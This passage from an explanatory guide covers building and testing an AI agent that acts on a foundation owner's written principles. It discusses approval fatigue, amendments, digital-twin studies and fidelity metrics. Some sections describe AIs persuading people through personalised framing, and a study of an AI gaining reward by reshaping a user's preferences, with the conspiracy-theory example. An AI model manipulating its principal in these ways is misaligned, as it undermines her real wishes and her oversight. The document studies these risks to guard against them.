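It should also avoid using what it knows about her to make an option more attractive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's background and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. Those participants noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or more correct. An agent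 built on Lind's principles could easily write "as someone who values loyalty", and she might agree for that reason alone.

Even a neutral question can make people check an agent's work less carefully. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people review an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, some of which broke a stated requirement. People who had first answered two questions spent 55 seconds on each plan and accepted 52% of the faulty ones. The others spent 81 seconds and accepted 39%. People who had answered questions were especially likely to miss mistakes in the part the questions covered. For example, someone who chose to install a lock themselves might accept a plan that respected that choice but delivered the lock a week too late. The assistant also tailored its plans to their answers, so the questions alone may not explain the whole difference. After Lind answers the question about the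 merger, the agent should still show her the reserves calculation separately, because she may assume the agent got the rest right.

### When approval becomes automatic

If the agent asks too often, Lind will stop reading its requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking. In about 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do, though some reports may fall into both groups.

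Frequent approval is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. If Lind approves ten grants in 40 seconds without opening a file, the agent shouldn't treat those approvals as considered decisions, let alone as a change to her rule.

The builder can reduce requests by letting Lind approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this approach in some existing agents. Lind could also give a limited permission, such as treating a merged charity as a grantee until the end of the year if the grantee was the larger partner in the merger. Questions that can wait could go into a weekly list. Each payment that nobody can recover should still get its own request, with the amount and the consequences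 at the top.

The agent also needs a rule for when Lind doesn't reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which tested the software that runs agents, recommends that such software never answer an approval request automatically. It describes a case where a program shut down with a request still open, and the agent interpreted the resulting "cancel" as the user's refusal. If Lind hasn't replied by the charity's deadline, the agent can follow its default, but it should log the outcome of the request as "no answer", not "refused by Lind".

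### Turning an answer into an amendment

Suppose Lind replies that the merged charity should count as a grantee. If the reply stays in a chat log, the agent may ask again next year, or a search may return it for a case she never meant it to cover. The agent should ask whether her answer applies only to this charity or to later ones too. If it applies more widely, the agent can draft an amendment for her to approve:

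> *Added 12 May.* An organisation formed by a merger counts as one we have funded before if our former grantee brought in more than half of its income. *Source:* my answer on the merged charity's application. *Review:* next May. The rule stays in force until I withdraw it.

Lind only said yes to one charity. The half-income test is new, so she should check that it is what she meant. Before she approves it, the agent can apply the draft to the 30 low-reserve files and show her any results that would change. This can reveal an unintended exception while it is easy to remove.

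The date lets a later reader judge each decision by the text in force when the agent made it. The old wording should stay on file for the same reason. Lind must also be able to withdraw the amendment without explaining why. The agent should then stop any unpaid grant that depends on it and cancel related requests, so that a late click on an old message can't approve anything. In *Proactive Service Agents*, only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change what an agent is allowed to do. By that standard, a friendly remark from Lind about mergers wouldn't be enough.

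### Decisions that the agent has influenced

Once the agent has worked for a while, its advice partly shapes Lind's new decisions. Xu and colleagues describe personalised agents as a loop in which the agent's actions shape what the person does next, and the agent learns from the result. Suppose Lind would fund 30% of low-reserve applicants on her own. The agent always recommends refusal, and she gives way in half of the cases she would otherwise have funded, so she funds only 15%. A builder who retrains the agent on these decisions will conclude that she has become stricter, although her own view may not have changed.

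An agent can also have a reason to produce such changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose preferences change and can be influenced by the AI that serves them. A natural goal for the AI is to maximise

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *θ<sub>t</sub>* stands for the person's preferences and beliefs at time *t*, and *R* scores each step by the preferences they have at that moment. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first time costs 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and from then on each one earns 100. Any AI that plans more than two steps ahead will do it. An agent that earns points whenever Lind approves its recommendations could similarly gain by making her easier to satisfy.

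If Bob is already a believer when the AI first learns his preferences, scoring everything by those original preferences will lead the AI to try to keep him one, even though this method seems safer. Asking him again won't necessarily help, because he may sincerely repeat what the AI has led him to think. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either allows influence people might object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One goal permits only actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, and in some of their examples this leaves the AI unable to do anything.

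They don't offer a general solution, but Lind's builder can measure how much the agent influences her decisions. The agent could send her one in five low-reserve applications, chosen at random, without advice. If she funds 30% of those and 15% of the rest, the gap estimates the agent's influence. She sees so few low-reserve applications, though, that a reliable estimate would take years. The builder should record whether she saw a recommendation before each new decision and give more weight to decisions she made without one. The agent's training shouldn't reward it for her approval.

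The agent may have influenced Lind for the better, for example by reminding her of a risk she used to overlook, and she may be glad to have become stricter. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed without it. If the decisions Lind makes with the agent's advice differ greatly from those she makes without it, that could be the signal to stop and show her both sets. She can then say which she prefers, though the agent may have influenced that judgement too by then.

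### When Lind can no longer answer

If Lind dies or loses the capacity to decide, her text becomes fixed. The agent should then send its questions to the person she named. That person's replies can determine what the foundation does, but they aren't new evidence of what Lind wanted. The log should record the replies under that person's name, and any new rules should go in a separate document, so that later readers don't mistake a successor's policy for Lind's.

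The agent should also decide fewer cases itself. It can keep applying the clause to ordinary cases, but it should refer cases her text doesn't mention, such as a merger or a guarantor, to her successor, even if it is fairly sure how she would have decided. Nobody can now correct its picture of her, which will become outdated. Six months of reserves might be a sensible minimum while governments pay charities on time, but a poor one if they start paying a year late. Her reason for the rule, that unfinished projects can leave people worse off, will probably stay useful for longer than the number. The successor can use that reason to set a new minimum without claiming that Lind chose it.

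## Testing whether the agent is faithful to the person

An agent that applied Lind's original reserves rule every time, and matched her wherever the rule didn't apply, would agree with 191 of her 200 decisions, or 95.5%. It would be wrong about all nine of her departures from the rule, but these are too rare to affect an overall score much.

### Scoring the conflicts separately

The builder should sort the test cases into groups before scoring them. This table compares the rule-follower with a second agent, which has learned Lind's exception for existing grantees but gets about a tenth of the other cases wrong:

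| Cases | Rule-follower | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule doesn't apply (170) | 170 | 153 |
| Rule applies and Lind followed it (21) | 21 | 19 |
| Rule applies and Lind departed from it (9) | 0 | 8 |
| Overall | 95.5% | 90% |

The second agent scores lower overall, but it is the only one that would fund the eight existing grantees. Its result of eight out of nine is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to almost 100%, so the builder needs more conflict cases than the record contains.

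The right answer also depends on the agent's job. An agent that predicts Lind's decisions should expect her to make all nine grants. An agent that makes decisions for her under her amended clause should send her friend's application to a colleague, so it can match at most 199 of the 200 decisions. If it matched all 200, it would have copied a grant that Lind told it not to treat as a precedent.

### What to compare a score with

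In the 30 low-reserve cases, an agent that refused everyone would be right 70% of the time. Suppose Lind's self-agreement rate on such cases is 82%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the common practice of dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's self-agreement rate, so that a score of 1 means the agent matches the person as well as the person does on a second try. By that measure, the agent that refuses everyone scores 0.85, which looks high for an agent that ignores the differences between cases.

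A more informative measure subtracts what an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the person:

$$F = \frac{A - B}{S - B}$$

Here *A* is the agent's accuracy, *S* is the person's self-agreement rate, and *B* is the accuracy of the same model when it sees the applications but none of Lind's principles or decisions. If that model refuses everyone, *B* is 70%. With *S* at 82%, an agent that scores 76% then has an *F* of 0.5, whereas dividing *A* by *S* would give 0.93.

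An agent can agree with Lind more often than she agrees with herself, because she can lapse on either of the two occasions used to measure her self-agreement. An agent that always gives her usual answer will miss only when she lapses in the decision it is trying to match. If she lapses 10% of the time, the agent would agree with her 90% of the time, compared with her self-agreement rate of 82%.

### Four tests

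*Held-out decisions* are real decisions that the builder keeps out of the agent's inputs and uses to test it. The builder should split the person's decisions by date, giving the agent the earlier ones and testing it on the later ones. With a random split, the agent could use Lind's notes from June to predict what she did in March. But a test on the last 50 of her 200 decisions will include only about seven or eight low-reserve cases and two departures.

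Lind and the builder also fitted the amended clause to the 30 low-reserve cases, so only new applications can test it fairly. The agent records its answer before Lind decides, and she doesn't see it until she has finished. Comparing their answers shows how well the agent predicts her, but not whether she would stand by her decisions.

Matched cases can supply the conflicts that the record lacks. The builder has already used them to look for bias in Lind, and can now use them on the agent. The agent's answer should change from a grant to a refusal when an excellent new applicant's reserves fall from 6.1 months to 5.9. Changing the applicant's town shouldn't affect the answer. If a friend of Lind's replaces a stranger as the charity's leader, the agent should pass the application to a colleague. The builder can run hundreds of these pairs on the agent, which would exhaust a person. They show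 which facts change the agent's answer, but not whether the same facts would change Lind's, so Lind should first write down her own answers to a sample.

In a blind comparison, people who know Lind read her answer and the agent's answer to the same application and guess which is hers. If they can't tell, they will be right about half the time. With 50 pairs, they would get 32 or more right by luck only about 3% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research programme on AI personality clones, distinguishes this kind of test from checking whether a clone gives the same questionnaire answers as the person. The builder should put both answers into the same format, or the judges may recognise Lind by her typing errors. Passing would show that the agent sounds like her and gives the sort of reasons she gives, but it could still fund the wrong charities.

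The last test is Lind's own verdict. She should read the application and both answers, without labels, and pick the answer she would stand by. She should then read the reasons for each, also unlabelled, and choose again. If she switches to the agent's answer only after reading its reasons, the agent may have corrected a mistake or may just have argued more persuasively.

The wording of the question matters too. Lind will endorse the grant to her friend's charity if the builder asks "What would you do?", but she may not if the builder asks "What should the agent do?" Her answer to the second question is the one to use for an agent that makes decisions.

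### Prediction and endorsement

Suppose the agent matches Lind on 32 of 40 new applications, so its prediction score is 80%. She then reviews all eight mismatches and decides that the agent was right in five. She also reviews eight random matches and rejects one, which suggests that the agent repeated her mistakes in about four of the 32 matches. Her endorsement score for the agent is therefore about 33 out of 40, or 83%.

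The two scores are close, but they count about nine of the 40 cases differently. The builder needs Lind to review the matches to find mistakes that she and the agent share, and the mismatches to learn when the agent improved on her decisions.

Endorsement isn't a perfect standard either. Lind may be too embarrassed to disown a decision, or too impressed by a fluent explanation to question it. Her verdict also needs a repeat test, because she may give a different one next month.

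### Digital copies of real people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of AI copies of individuals. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered survey questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

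The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* explains that the copies reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own, so the figure isn't the share of answers the copies got right. Copies given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale.

The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the unadjusted scores:

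| What the copy had to go on | Survey answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Only the most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these copies closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. To make the test fair, Park and colleagues checked every pairing of survey and interview questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions. The self-written paragraph was almost useless, though it described people's background and personality rather than their rules for decisions.

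The games are closer to Lind's problem because the choices cost people money, and the extra information didn't help there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies missed people's choices by an average of 0.27 when given only demographic facts and 0.29 when given the interview and survey. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The copies tended to choose what would earn the most, and more information about the person didn't change that. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

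Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test and got worse results. They built copies of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from privacy to hiring algorithms. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a copy that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

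| What the copy had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 that a model reached with no personal information. Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X* study similarly found that most of the improvement in ratings came without any personal component. The correlation shows a clearer benefit because it measures whether the copies reflect differences between people. If two people answer 2 and 4, copies that answer 3 and 5 have the same average error as copies that both answer 3, but only the first pair shows who gave the higher answer.

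Peng and colleagues also found that the copies' answers were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues ran a similar check on 200 participants and found the opposite for their best copies, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed copy 64% of the time. Better models may explain part of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mainly used the older GPT-4.1. But Peng and colleagues also tested their copies on new studies that were less similar to the questions the copies had learned from. Lind's agent will face familiar cases, such as another grantee with thin reserves, and unfamiliar ones, such as a merger.

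Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins built with six models on 17 tasks. Accuracy was 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. The twins also lacked many human biases. In one scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused in the five models with reported figures.

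An agent with fewer biases than Lind would predict her decisions poorly, though a builder might welcome it. It could also replace her priorities with the model's own standard for a sensible decision. Peng and colleagues found that copies were especially inaccurate where people might want to look good, and that the copies seemed to give the more socially acceptable answer. An agent with that tendency might follow a principle Lind wrote for donors more closely than she does.

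In a second experiment, Zhang and Ma told copies the date and the state of the COVID-19 pandemic at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but their accuracy hardly changed. The builder should therefore test whether Lind's agent takes dates into account, for example by giving it the old and new versions of her clause and an application that arrived after the old version but before the new one.

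None of these studies gave a copy a rule that its owner had written and then broken, so they don't show how an agent would handle a conflict like Lind's. They do show that a high average score can hide a lack of knowledge about the individual, which *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found for personality questionnaires.

### Ray Dalio's clone

Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, has an AI clone, Digital Ray, that starts from his written principles. He says in Markets Media's *Ray Dalio Launches “Digital Ray”* (2025) that he has spent 35 years writing down nearly all his principles and criteria for making decisions. The clone also learned from his books and interviews. Entrepreneur's *76-Year-Old Billionaire Ray Dalio Wants People to Ask Him Questions* reports that he has asked his followers for questions about gold and used his answers to train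 it further.

Dalio told Fortune's readers and his own followers that talking to his AI clone was about 95% as good as talking to him about life and work, and about 80% as good on markets, economics and politics. He based these estimates on ratings from people who had tested the clone.

Those figures measure how satisfied testers were with a conversation, not the share of Dalio's decisions that the clone would have matched. There is also no score for an uninformed model to compare them with, and a general chatbot that had read his published books might get good ratings too. The figures also don't show how the clone handles conflicts between his principles and his conduct. If such a conflict mattered in one conversation out of 20, the clone could mishandle every one of those conversations and still be 95% as good.

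A reporter for Fortune found one mismatch between Dalio's views and his AI clone's answers. Dalio has repeatedly warned of a government debt crisis, but the clone firmly predicted that politicians would avert one. When the reporter showed it Dalio's warnings, it replied that a crisis was possible but still not inevitable. A single conversation with a test version can't establish an error rate, but it shows why a tester should compare particular answers with the person's known views, as well as asking whether the clone sounds right.

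Dalio also checks the clone's answers himself against what he would say, according to IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's 'Digital Ray' AI Twin Thinks Like Him*. This is a useful way to test whether he endorses the answers, but it covers only what he would say, and his conduct could differ from his principles without his noticing. He could learn more by setting aside a random fifth of his answers to followers before training, then comparing them with the clone's answers to the same questions. To test for conflicts, he would also need a record of decisions that went against his principles.

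### Whether the agent follows its own principles

Even an agent with a perfect copy of Lind's clause may not act on it. Language models can state one principle and choose by another, much as people do. *Alignment Revisited* measured this by asking models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, then giving them specific cases that changed one fact at a time. Its measure of the gap is

$$D = \left| P(A \mid \text{case}) - P(A) \right|$$

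where *P*(*A*) is how often the model favours principle *A* in general and *P*(*A* | case) is how often it chooses the option that fits *A* in specific cases. If a model always endorses a principle but follows it in six cases out of ten, *D* is 0.4. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

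Some of these gaps aren't real contradictions. For example, one general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and a model can answer yes without sharing that priority. The matched cases are more convincing evidence of a contradiction. GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking partner for a man called Peter and the better-paid one for a woman called Kate, though Peter and Kate had the same income and looks. It cited compatibility as the reason for its choice for Kate and didn't mention her sex, so Lind's builder shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation to find out which fact changed its answer.

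Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested models on medical diagnosis. A model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision. From these answers, they used the formula for noisy choice to infer how the model weighed false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals.

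The same method could test how Lind's agent handles cases that her clause doesn't settle. Suppose the builder tells it that funding a project that collapses costs 10 points, refusing a sound one costs 4, and asking Lind costs 1. If *q* is the chance of collapse, the expected costs are

$$C_{\text{fund}} = 10q, \qquad C_{\text{refuse}} = 4(1-q), \qquad C_{\text{ask}} = 1$$

The agent should ask whenever *q* is between 10% and 75%. If it asks only between 20% and 50%, it is acting as if each question carried a 2-point penalty, regardless of how it describes its instructions.

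When Yamin and colleagues asked models to state their own costs, those costs accounted for only 24–60% of the models' decisions, while costs inferred from the decisions accounted for 61–82%. The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers chose them to fit those same decisions. The gap was only about one percentage point for Llama 4 Scout, but more than 50 for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. All four models are older than those a builder would use now, so the gaps may have changed.

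Telling the models which costs to use helped only partly. Their choices usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. Giving a model the probability of illness also made it defer less often. Similarly, if the builder adds a risk score to each application, Lind's agent might stop referring some cases to her. The builder should repeat the tests after any such change, even one that seems only to add information.

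The simplest check is to give the agent the same application ten times, with the facts in a different order each time. If it funds the charity in seven runs and refuses it in three, the result depends partly on luck. Each run needs a new session, because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply repeat them.

### Signs of failure

Most of these signs have more than one possible cause, so the builder should check the likely one before changing the agent.

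| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| High overall score, but low on conflicts | The agent applies the text without its exceptions |
| A deciding agent matches even the decisions Lind disowns | It treats her whole record as precedent |
| It agrees with an uninformed model more often than with Lind | The model's general habits outweigh her principles and decisions |
| It does well on old decisions and badly on new ones | The old answers were in its inputs, or Lind has changed her mind |
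| A change of town or the order of facts alters its answer | It is reacting to irrelevant details, or its answers are unstable |
| Moving reserves across the six-month line makes no difference | It isn't applying the rule, or it has miscalculated the reserves |
| Colleagues can't tell its answers from Lind's, but she rejects its decisions | It has learned her style better than her priorities |
| Lind prefers its answers only after she reads its reasons | It has found a fact she missed, or it is persuading her |
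| It is stricter or more high-minded than Lind | It follows principles she wrote for an audience, or gives socially acceptable answers |
| It states the clause correctly but decides differently | Its stated principles don't control its choices |
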